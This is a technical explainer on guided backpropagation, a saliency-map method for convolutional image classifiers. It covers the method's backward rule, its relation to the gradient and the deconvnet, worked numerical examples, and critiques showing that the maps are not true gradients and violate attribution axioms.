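# Guided backpropagation: how it draws saliency maps and what the maps show

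## Convolutional networks, gradients and saliency maps

Guided backpropagation is a 2014 method for drawing saliency maps of convolutional neural networks. These networks recognise images by passing them through many layers of small learned filters. A saliency map is an image the same size as the input that is meant to mark the pixels on which the network's output depends. Guided backpropagation changes one step in the standard calculation of the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels.

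### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional layer applies small filters to overlapping patches of its input. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. The sums, arranged by position, form a new grid called the feature map. Each output number depends on only a few inputs, and the layer uses the same weights at every position (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

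A 3×3 filter whose columns hold the weights −1, 0 and 1 responds to vertical edges that run from dark on the left to light on the right, wherever they lie in the image. Over a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) except for a right-hand column of brightness 1, the sum is 3, and over the mirror image of that patch it is −3. In a real network, training sets the weights. A layer has many filters, each of which produces a feature map, and each filter in the next layer extends across all of these maps.

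The network then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the convolution's output. This is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Its input is called the pre-activation. In the example, a pre-activation of 3 stays 3, and −3 becomes 0. Without a nonlinear step between them, any number of convolutions in a row would amount to a single linear function of the pixels. At intervals, the network also applies max-pooling, which divides each feature map into small patches and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the grid and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

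Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built a family of networks from these parts, including one with 16 layers of weights, usually called VGG-16. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Thirteen convolutional layers follow, each with 3-by-3 filters and a ReLU. Five max-pooling layers among them each halve the height and width, which shrinks the grid from 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 512. A unit (one number in a layer's output) depends on a larger part of the image in later layers. Two 3-by-3 layers in a row cover a 5-by-5 patch, three cover a 7-by-7 patch, and pooling widens the patch much faster.

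The last three layers of VGG-16 are dense, which means that each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the layer below. They have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. Most of what the network stores is here: the first dense layer alone accounts for about 103 million of some 138 million parameters, whereas the first convolutional layer has fewer than 2,000. The 1,000 final units correspond to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare such networks. Their values are the logits, the raw class scores, and no ReLU follows them. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

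$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Backpropagation

The gradient of a function lists, for each input, how fast the output changes when only that input changes slightly. A network is a chain of functions, one per layer, so by the chain rule its derivative is the product of the layers' derivatives. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by starting at the output and working down, reusing at each layer the result from the layer above. In training, the output is a measure of error, and its derivatives with respect to the weights determine how to adjust them. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed, the output is a score that the user picks, and the calculation continues down to the pixels.

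The backward signal is the quantity passed down through the layers. A convolutional or dense layer is linear apart from its bias, so the operation it applies to the backward signal is linear too. Dumoulin and Visin write out the case of a 3-by-3 filter on a 4-by-4 image. The convolution is a matrix that turns 16 numbers into 4, and the transpose of that matrix turns the 4 numbers of the backward signal into 16. A max-pooling layer sends the signal for each patch to the position that held the maximum and sends zero to the other positions.

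At a ReLU the rule follows from the slope of max(0, t), which is 1 for positive t and 0 for negative t. If $z$ is the pre-activation, $h = \max(0, z)$ the output and $S$ the score, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial S}{\partial h} & \text{if } z > 0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

During the backward pass, a ReLU unit that was off in the forward pass blocks the gradient, because a slight change in its pre-activation would leave its output at zero. A unit that was on passes the gradient unchanged. ReLU has a kink at exactly zero and therefore no derivative there, so the usual convention is to use 0.

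A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see this at work. Let

$$S = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2).$$

At the input (1, 1) the pre-activations are 1 and 2, so both units are on. The ReLUs pass the backward signals 3 and −2, and the gradient at the input is 3·(2, −1) − 2·(1, 1) = (4, −5). Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 confirms the first component, since the score rises from −1 to −0.6, four times the change in the input. At the input (1, 3) the pre-activations are −1 and 4. The first unit is off and blocks its signal of 3, so the gradient is (−2, −2).

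In the first of these calculations, the −2 passed through just as the 3 did, because in the true gradient, whether a signal passes depends only on the sign of the pre-activation. In guided backpropagation, it also depends on the sign of the signal itself.

### The gradient map

The simplest saliency map is a picture of this gradient. Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed the local gradient of a class probability as the explanation of a single classification, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. For an image $I_0$ and a class $c$ they approximate the score near $I_0$ by a linear function,

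$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

and display $w$ as an image. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map takes the largest of their absolute values. One backward pass is enough to compute it.

They differentiated the logit and not the softmax probability. Their argument for this, which they gave for a related method, is that a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. The derivative of the softmax makes the same point:

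$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}\right).$$

Every class contributes to it, and when the network is nearly certain of class $c$, the two terms in the bracket almost cancel. Using the logit keeps the map to one class, but the map then leaves out the competing classes.

By the definition of a derivative, a bright pixel in the map is one where a slight change would alter the score a great deal. Simonyan and colleagues also expected such pixels to lie on the object. Some evidence for this comes from their entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which used the maps. Their program took the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest, and drew a box around the result. It missed on 46.4%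 of test images, with five guesses allowed for each. The contest winner missed on 29.9%, but had trained on the locations of objects, whereas the network behind the maps was trained only on class labels. The bright pixels do therefore tend to fall on the object. The result is much weaker evidence about any individual pixel, because the boxes also depended heavily on the segmentation step.

A gradient saliency map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, rather than how much the pixel contributes to it. The difference is plainest with a linear score. If $S = w \cdot x$, the derivative with respect to pixel $x_i$ is $w_i$, so the map is just the weights (or their absolute values). Every input gets the same map, and a pixel with the value 0, which adds nothing to $w \cdot x$, still appears bright if its weight is large. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues,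 2018) uses the linear case to show that the gradient has to change when the model does, since replacing the weights with random numbers turns the map into white noise.

Much of this carries over to a deep network with ReLUs and max-pooling. As long as no pre-activation changes sign and no pooling maximum moves to a different position, the score is exactly a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, and the gradient map holds the weights of that function. These weights depend on the image because it determines which units are on, as in the step from (1, 1) to (1, 3) in the small example. A larger change, such as painting over a dog's ear, usually switches many units on or off, so the gradient at the original image no longer reliably predicts how the score changes.

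The gradient map of a deep network looks noisy. Strong values appear in scattered specks, some of them on the background, and the object's outline is often hard to make out. This is a common complaint, and several methods try to reduce the noise. Adebayo and colleagues describe one, SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), treats such post-processing as a separate class of methods. Guided backpropagation produces maps that look far cleaner, which is a large part of its appeal.

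### What excites a unit, and why the network chose a class

People have used saliency maps to answer two different questions, which are easily confused. One is which pattern in the image strongly activates a given unit. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the deconvnet, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, for this purpose in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It projects the activity of a unit in an intermediate layer back to the pixels. This is useful because it is often unclear which feature the images that most strongly activate a unit have in common, a difficulty that the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) also raises.

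The other question is why the network chose this class for this image. The answer has to account for what the later layers do with the unit's output. If a unit responds to pointed ears, a map that shows the ears describes the unit well. But the later layers may give that unit zero or negative weight in the score for "tabby cat", in which case the same map would be a misleading explanation of the decision.

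The gradient of a class logit comes closer to explaining the network's choice of class than the gradient of an intermediate unit, but it is still not a full explanation. Striped fur may raise the logits of "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" equally, in which case it doesn't help the network choose between them. The gradient of the difference between the two logits would be more relevant there. A map that explains a choice of class should at least change when the learned weights change. It should also change when a different class is selected, provided that the network uses different evidence for the two classes. A sharp picture of the ears doesn't show that a map meets either condition.

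### Measuring how alike two maps are

Researchers commonly use two measures of similarity to check whether a map has changed. One of them, Spearman's rank correlation, replaces each pixel's value with its rank within its own map, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no monotonic relation) to 1 (same order). Researchers compute it on either the signed values or their absolute values. If every value in a map changes sign, the signed version gives −1, while the absolute version gives 1.

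SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from work on the quality of compressed and distorted pictures by Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*. It compares two images window by window, for brightness, contrast and structure. With means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the pixel values in a window, and two small constants that keep the denominator away from zero, the usual form is

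$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

The score for the whole image is the average over windows. Identical images score 1.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random masks to find out how unrelated maps score. Both versions of the rank correlation, and the SSIM, were within 0.001 of zero, so noise does not produce high values on either measure. A low value is harder to interpret. According to a theorem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), uncorrelated random noise minimises the expected size of the SSIM, so a method whose maps are already noisy can score low for that reason alone.

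## The backward rule of guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* as a modification of the deconvnet, an established tool for visualising what a network's units have learned. When they applied the deconvnet to an image classifier they had trained without max-pooling, it gave no recognisable picture for the higher layers. They changed how the backward signal passes through a ReLU, and the pictures became sharp.

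### The deconvnet and its switches

Zeiler and co-workers first proposed deconvolutional networks to learn features from unlabelled images. Zeiler and Fergus later used them to examine networks that were already trained. Their deconvnet runs the trained network's filters and pooling layers in reverse and does no learning of its own.

To picture one unit, researchers run an image through the network, set every other activation in that unit's layer to zero, and send the remaining activation back down towards the pixels. Each layer on the way down involves three operations.

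The deconvnet's first step is unpooling. Max-pooling has no exact inverse, so during the forward pass the deconvnet records the position of the maximum in each patch. These recorded positions are called switches. For example, if a 2-by-2 patch has 1 and 5 in its top row and 2 and 0 in its bottom row, pooling keeps the 5 and the switch records "top right". If that patch then receives a value of 0.7 in the backward pass, unpooling puts 0.7 at the top right and zeros in the other three positions.

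The deconvnet then rectifies the signal, setting negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a feature map has no negative values after passing through a ReLU in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction of it should have none either. Finally, the deconvnet filters the signal with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Because the switches come from one particular image, the result resembles a small piece of that image. Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each feature map across a set of validation images and showed their projections next to the corresponding image patches. For one map in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also tested some projections against the network's behaviour instead of judging them only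 by how they looked. When they slid a grey square across an image and it covered the region visible in the projection, the feature map's activity dropped strongly. They showed this for only three images.

The deconvnet's pictures depended heavily on the switches. Before *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) included deconvnet pictures for different kinds of pooling. The reconstruction kept many edges of the input image with max-pooling, but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no maximum to record. This is probably because max-pooling mostly selects units that were on, so the switches carry some of the information in the forward mask.

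Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet matches backpropagation of the gradient except at the ReLU. At a convolutional layer, both convolve with the flipped filter. At a max-pooling layer, both send the signal back to the position of the maximum, which the deconvnet reads from its switches. One can therefore treat the deconvnet as a backward pass with a non-standard ReLU rule.

### A network without max-pooling

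Springenberg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether convolutional networks need pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution of stride 2, whose filter moves two positions at a time and so halves the height and width of the grid. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best of these networks misclassified 9.08% of the test images, compared with 9.31% for a network of about the same size that kept max-pooling.

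Springenberg and colleagues then trained a larger version on ImageNet. It has 12 convolutional layers, called conv1 to conv12, and no dense layers. The last convolution produces 1,000 feature maps, one per class, and the network averages each map over its 6-by-6 positions to get the class scores. Its top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, was 41.2%. The 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues had reached 40.7% with about six times as many parameters. Springenberg and colleagues described their ImageNet run as a proof of concept, and they turned to visualisation partly because a full comparison of networks at this scale would have taken too much computing time. They presented the work in 2015 in the workshop track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

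Without pooling layers there are no switches, so the deconvnet's backward pass uses nothing from the image except the strength of the starting activation. It therefore produces one fixed picture for each filter. In the lowest layers this was an advantage, since the pictures showed the learned patterns directly. Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular orientation, usually appear in the first layer, but the ImageNet network had them only in its third.

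In higher layers, the fixed pictures had no sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explained this by invariance. A unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a single picture can show, but a unit in a high layer may respond to a dog's head in many poses, which no single picture can capture. A useful picture of a high-layer unit therefore has to be based on a particular image and show what in that image activated the unit.

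Even without pooling, ordinary backpropagation depends on the input image, because each ReLU blocks the signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass. Springenberg and colleagues therefore added this forward mask to the deconvnet's rectification. In their account, the pattern of active ReLUs replaces the missing switches. The pattern is detailed, with about 3.2 million on-or-off values (224 × 224 × 64) in VGG-16's first convolutional layer alone. The network's first pooling layer supplies about 800,000 switches, each with four possible positions.

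### Three rules for one ReLU

Let $y$ be the pre-activation of a ReLU unit (written $z$ in the previous section), $R$ the backward signal that arrives at its output from the layer above, and $T$ the signal that it passes down. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put the three rules in a common form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
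T_{\text{gradient}} &= R\cdot \mathbb{1}[y>0],\\
T_{\text{deconvnet}} &= R\cdot \mathbb{1}[R>0],\\
T_{\text{guided}} &= R\cdot \mathbb{1}[y>0]\cdot \mathbb{1}[R>0].
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The gradient applies the forward mask, the deconvnet applies backward rectification, and guided backpropagation applies both. Here are the three rules for four units with pre-activations (2, −1, 3, 0.5) and incoming signals (−2, 3, 1, −0.5):

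| | Passes R where | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation y | | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Incoming signal R | | −2 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | y > 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off during the forward pass, but the deconvnet still passes its signal of 3. Units 1 and 4 were on and carry negative signals, which the gradient keeps and the other two rules drop. Guided backpropagation passes only the signal of unit 3, the only unit that was on and carries a positive signal.

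At a single ReLU layer, the guided signal is the positive part of the gradient signal. But setting the negative values of an ordinary gradient map to zero does not produce the guided map, because the rule acts at every ReLU and the layers in between mix the surviving signals.

Springenberg and colleagues gave a different reason from Zeiler and Fergus for blocking negative signals. They wrote that a negative signal corresponds to a unit that decreases the activation of the higher unit they want to visualise. Blocking it leaves the units that increase that activation. They called the method "guided" because the signal from the higher layers gives ordinary backpropagation additional guidance about what to let through. Guerzhoy (2017) gave the same intuition in the lecture slides *Understanding How ConvNets See*. If a unit detects an image feature, the user wants to see that feature and has no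 interest in pixels that suppress the unit somewhere along the way.

This reasoning is sensible if the question is what excites a unit, but it holds exactly only at the first ReLU layer the backward signal reaches. There the signal is still the true gradient, so a negative value means that raising the unit's output slightly would lower the target. Further down, the signal has already lost its negative parts at least once, and its sign no longer reliably indicates which way the target would move.

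Guided backpropagation differs from the deconvnet by applying the forward mask, and from the gradient by rectifying the backward signal. Descriptions of the method sometimes confuse these differences. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) introduces it as a way to prevent the backpropagation of negative gradients "found in the deconvolution approach", but the deconvnet already blocks negative signals.

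### From a chosen unit to the pixels

For a whole layer the rule has a compact matrix form, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write as

$$r_l = W_l^{T}\,\big[M_l\, r_{l+1}\big]^{+}.$$

Here $r_{l+1}$ is the backward signal arriving at the outputs of layer $l$, and $r_l$ is the signal leaving at its inputs. $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that was on and a 0 for each that was off. $[\cdot]^{+}$ sets negative entries to zero, and $W_l^{T}$ is the transpose of the layer's weight matrix. The formula covers both dense and convolutional layers. Removing $[\cdot]^{+}$ gives the gradient, and removing $M_l$ gives the deconvnet.

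The small network from the previous section,

$$S = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2),$$

shows the three rules at work down to the input. The backward signals at its two ReLUs are always 3 and −2. At the input (1, 1), where the gradient is (4, −5), guided backpropagation blocks the −2 and passes the 3, which gives 3·(2, −1) = (6, −3). The deconvnet gives (6, −3) too, since both units are on and the forward mask has nothing to block.

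At the input (1, 3), the first unit is off and the gradient is (−2, −2). The deconvnet gives (6, −3) again, because this network has no pooling and the deconvnet's rule does not depend on which units were on. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0), because the forward mask blocks the 3 and the rectification blocks the −2. A guided map can therefore be blank at an input where the score still changes with every pixel.

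In VGG-16, for example, the calculation begins with an ordinary forward pass. The program stores the sign of every pre-activation in the 15 ReLU layers and the position of every maximum in the five pooling layers. The user then picks a unit. If the unit is a class logit, the backward pass starts from a list of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 at the chosen class and zeros elsewhere.

Multiplying this list by the transpose of the last dense layer gives 4,096 numbers, the weights that connect the units below to the chosen logit. The guided rule keeps a number only if its unit was on and its weight is positive. The signal then goes through the transpose of the next dense layer to another 4,096 units, where the rule applies again. The transpose of the first dense layer produces 25,088 numbers, which the program rearranges into 512 grids of 7 by 7.

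From here the signal moves back through the convolutional part of the network. The program handles pooling layers and convolutions as in ordinary backpropagation and applies the guided rule at each ReLU. The transposed filters of the first convolutional layer then produce the guided map, an array of the same shape as the image. No ReLU lies between the first convolution and the image, so nothing rectifies the final result, and the map contains both positive and negative values, such as the −3 in the small example.

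The procedure for a hidden unit differs only in its starting point. The program places a 1 at that unit and zeros at all others in the layer, and it does not use the layers above. Pixels outside the image patch that can influence the unit receive exactly zero. The program can also start from the unit's activation instead of 1, as Zeiler and Fergus did. Multiplying the input to any backward step by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so this choice changes only the overall brightness of the map.

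### The original experiments

Springenberg and colleagues first applied the method to hidden units in the middle of their ImageNet network. They selected filters in conv6 and conv9, found the ten image patches that activated each filter most strongly, and showed the guided map of each patch. The maps showed recognisable structure within the patches, even though the network had no switches.

These pictures depend on the choice of patches as well as on the backward rule. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) makes this point about Zeiler and Fergus's procedure, and it applies equally here. An image chosen because it strongly excites a unit is already representative of that unit before any backward pass. If ten patches all contain a dog's face, a method that only redrew the most prominent edges of each patch would also produce ten dogs' faces, and they too would look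 like a description of the filter.

Springenberg and colleagues next compared plain backpropagation, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. The deconvnet needed switches for a fair comparison, so they replaced the strides in the trained network with 2-by-2 max-pooling. They then visualised the largest activation in conv12, the last convolutional layer, and in the layer of averaged class scores that follows it. They reported that guided backpropagation produced strikingly better images. It worked equally well with and without switches, whereas the deconvnet failed completely without them.

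Springenberg and colleagues suggested that the deconvnet may have performed poorly because the max-pooling was inserted after training. A convolution of stride 2 keeps the value at one fixed position in each patch of four, whereas max-pooling keeps the largest of the four. The next layer therefore receives values at least as high as those its weights were fitted to, and often higher.

As a control, they used CaffeNet, the reference network of the Caffe software library, which was trained with max-pooling from the start. For four images, they visualised the largest activation in its last layer, which holds the class scores. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet. This removes the objection about the inserted pooling, at least for this network and these four images.

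A comparison by Mahendran and Vedaldi supports the finding about switches. They combined four ReLU rules (the three above and one that passes every signal unchanged) with two ways of reversing max-pooling, one that uses the switches and one that puts each value at the centre of its patch. They applied all eight combinations to a photograph of a trilobite to visualise the most active unit in a late pooling layer. The edges of the object appeared only with backward rectification. Switches made the picture slightly clearer, but even without them, combining the forward mask with backward rectification gave a picture that they considered arguably crisper than the deconvnet's. They named this combination DeSaliNet and noted its similarity to the method of Springenberg and colleagues.

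All of these comparisons were by eye. *Striving for Simplicity* reports error rates for its classifiers but no quantitative measure of its maps. Springenberg and colleagues did not cover the marked regions to see whether the unit's activity fell, as Zeiler and Fergus had done for the deconvnet, and they did not compare the maps of different units on the same image. Their evidence supports the claims that the maps are sharper and that the method works without switches, but it does not show whether the sharper maps are more accurate.

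Their stated aim was also narrower than many later uses of the method. They wanted to visualise the concepts that higher layers had learned, and to show the part of an image that most activates a given unit. They did not propose guided backpropagation as an explanation of why a network chooses one class over another. But two of their demonstrations used class scores, and a map of what activates a class score can easily be read as an explanation of why the network chose that class. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) interprets its maps in this way. It applies guided backpropagation, with the same ReLU rule, to the logits of a network that classifies heart recordings, and treats the map as a measure of how relevant each part of the recording is to the score.

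## Why the map is not a gradient, and what it leaves out

The value at a pixel in a guided map is not the effect that a small change in that pixel has on the score, although the values look like derivatives and people who read the map as a measure of relevance tend to treat them that way. Springenberg and colleagues note in a figure caption in their paper that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, only an "imputed version" of one.

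The small network $S = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$ shows how a guided map can differ from the gradient. At (1, 1) its guided map is (6, −3). Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 from there raises the score by 0.4, but if the 6 were a derivative, the score would rise by 0.6.

The guided map is, however, the exact gradient of an altered network. In this network, every ReLU unit that receives a negative signal in the guided pass stays fixed at its current output when the pixels change. A fixed unit sends nothing back, just as under the guided rule. In the example, the second unit stays at 2, the score becomes $3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) - 4$, and its gradient is (6, −3). Which units are fixed depends on the image and the chosen score, so no single altered network explains the maps of all images.

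Multiplying each value in the map by its input and adding the products also shows what the map leaves out. Because this network has no biases, the true gradient (4, −5) gives the actual score, 4 − 5 = −1. The guided map gives 6 − 3 = 3, which is the first unit's contribution alone.

### What "positive paths" means

The common description of guided backpropagation as keeping only positive paths is too strong for the standard rule. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, describes the displayed pixels as those that provide positive evidence all the way up the network and never depress features that activate the output neuron.

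A path runs from a pixel to the score through one unit in each layer. If all its units are on, the path contributes the product of its weights, and the true gradient is the sum of these products over all paths. Guided backpropagation adds up everything that arrives at a unit from the layer above before checking the sign of the total, rather than checking each path separately. For example, a unit that receives +3 and −1 passes on 2.

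Here is a network in which this happens:

$$S = \max(0,\ 3h) + \max(0,\ 5 - h), \qquad h = \max(0,\ x).$$

At $x = 1$ all three ReLUs are on. The two upper units each receive a signal of 1 and pass it down. The lower unit then receives 3 − 1 = 2 through its weights of 3 and −1. This is positive, so the guided map has the value 2 at $x$. The second upper unit raises the score, and raising $x$ lowers that unit's output, yet $x$ still appears in the map. The negative path only reduces its value from 3 to 2.

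The rule can also remove a positive path. If the weights are 1 and −3, so that $S = \max(0,\ h) + \max(0,\ 5 - 3h)$, the lower unit receives 1 − 3 = −2, and the rule blocks the whole sum, including the positive path's contribution of 1.

Some methods do filter each connection separately. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that start from the value of the score and share it out backwards, layer by layer, as "relevance". One of its rules, the $z^+$ rule, gives input $i$ of a layer the relevance

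$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[h_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [h_k w_{kj}]^+}\, R_j,$$

where $h_i$ is the input's value, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive it by expanding each unit's relevance around a point where that relevance is zero. They look for this point by changing only the inputs with positive weights, so inputs with negative weights get no credit. The table applies the different rules to the two networks at $x = 1$, counting the constant 5 as an input of its own:

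| Weights from h to the upper units | Gradient at x | Guided map at x | $z^+$ relevance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Only the $z^+$ rule counts the positive connection in full and ignores the negative one. Guided backpropagation adds the two contributions and passes the sum back only if it is positive.

Negative values in a guided map mark pixels that would excite the unit more if they were darker, so they do not count against the unit. They appear because nothing rectifies the last step. If a positive signal reaches the detector of dark-to-light edges, for example, the backward pass adds positive values to the right-hand column of the patch and negative values to the left-hand column.

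Sixt and colleagues point out that checking the sign of a sum also makes the backward pass a nonlinear function of the signal it starts from. The gradient of a difference between two logits is the difference between their gradients, but guided maps don't have this property. For example, an active unit with a weight of 2 to "tabby cat" and 3 to "tiger cat" passes 2 in the tabby map and 3 in the tiger map, so subtracting the second map from the first leaves −1 at that unit. If the backward pass instead starts from the tabby logit minus the tiger logit, the unit receives −1 and passes 0. A user who wants to know why the network preferred one cat to the other can therefore get two different pictures from the same method.

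### Inputs that matter and get zero

Much of the theory of attribution, which divides credit for one prediction among the inputs, is based on axioms that a method should satisfy. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace one group of these axioms to the 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that introduced Integrated Gradients. This method averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The sensitivity axiom in this group has two parts. If the input and the reference differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero value. If the function does not depend on a feature, that feature must receive zero.

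A function with two ReLUs is enough to break the first part:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max\big(0,\ x_1 - 1 - \max(0,\ x_2)\big).$$

At (3, 1) both ReLUs are on and $f = 1$. At (3, 0) the output is 2, so raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 halves the output. The backward pass starts with a 1, which passes through the outer ReLU, so $x_1$ receives 1 and the inner ReLU receives −1. In the true gradient the −1 continues to $x_2$, which gives (1, −1), but guided backpropagation blocks it and gives (1, 0).

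The backward signal reaching the inner ReLU is always −1 or 0, so guided backpropagation assigns $x_2$ zero at every input. Someone who looked only at guided maps of this function would conclude that it ignores $x_2$.

As Sarpong and Commey note, the plain gradient also fails this part of the axiom, because it is zero wherever the function is locally flat. For example, at (3, 3) both $f$ and its gradient are 0, although setting $x_2$ back to 0 would raise the output to 2. Guided backpropagation has the same weakness, and it also misses inputs to which the function is locally sensitive.

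Guided backpropagation also breaks the second part of the axiom, which the gradient satisfies. Suppose two active units both compute $\max(0,\ x)$ and enter the score with weights 1 and −1. They cancel, so the score does not depend on $x$, but guided backpropagation passes the 1 back, blocks the −1 and gives $x$ a value of 1. With weights of 1 and −2, the score falls as $x$ rises, but the map still gives $x$ a value of +1.

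The same thing happens in a network that *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses for a different purpose. The network computes the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \max(0,\ i_1 - i_2)$. At (5, 2) the output equals $i_2$, and small changes in $i_1$ don't affect it, so the gradient is (0, 1). In the guided pass, the ReLU receives −1 and blocks it. Only the direct connection from $i_1$ remains, so the map is (1, 0), which marks the wrong input.

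Wang and colleagues write that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation cannot identify negative influence on the output, which they call a clear drawback. Shrikumar and colleagues say only that both methods *can* fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively. Their wording is more accurate, because some negative influence remains in the sums.

They also tested the methods on trained networks when they proposed a rival, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. In one experiment, they generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. They trained a network with two convolutional layers to predict whether a sequence contained GATA1 motifs, whether it contained TAL1 motifs, and whether it contained both. They multiplied the guided map by the difference between the input and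 a reference, which worked better than using the map alone.

The two motifs occurred independently in the simulation, so the TAL1 motif should get a low score for the GATA1 question, but guided backpropagation gave it positive scores. For the question about both motifs, the guided scores were no higher when both were present than when only one was. However, in sequences with both motifs, guided backpropagation never gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less for that question, an error that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both occasionally made. Dropping negative signals would roughly explain these results, because it removes corrections that should cancel a positive score along with some that cancel it wrongly, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

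### Equal functions with different maps

A network that computes $-x$ with a single weight of −1 has no ReLUs, so its guided map is the same as its gradient, −1 everywhere. The same function can be computed with two ReLUs, as $\max(0,\ -x) - \max(0,\ x)$. At $x = 2$ the first ReLU is off, and the second is on but receives a backward signal of −1, which guided backpropagation sets to zero, so the map is 0. At $x = -2$ the second ReLU is off, and the first is on and receives +1, so the map is −1. The two networks therefore have different guided maps at every positive input, even though they compute the same function.

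Guided backpropagation violates implementation invariance, another axiom from the same group, which requires networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions. The gradient satisfies this axiom because a derivative depends only on how the output varies with the input.

The network with weights 3 and −1 gives a less contrived case. If we replace its lower unit $h$ with two identical copies, one feeding each upper unit, the network's outputs don't change. But the signals 3 and −1 now arrive at separate units, so the rule blocks the −1 and the value at $x$ goes from 2 to 3. Similarly, adding a ReLU directly to the input of any network whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 leaves every image unchanged but removes every negative value from the guided map.

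Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves both the network's function and the guided map unchanged, because no signal changes sign. The map can change when a rewriting of the network alters where signals are added together or where the ReLUs are.

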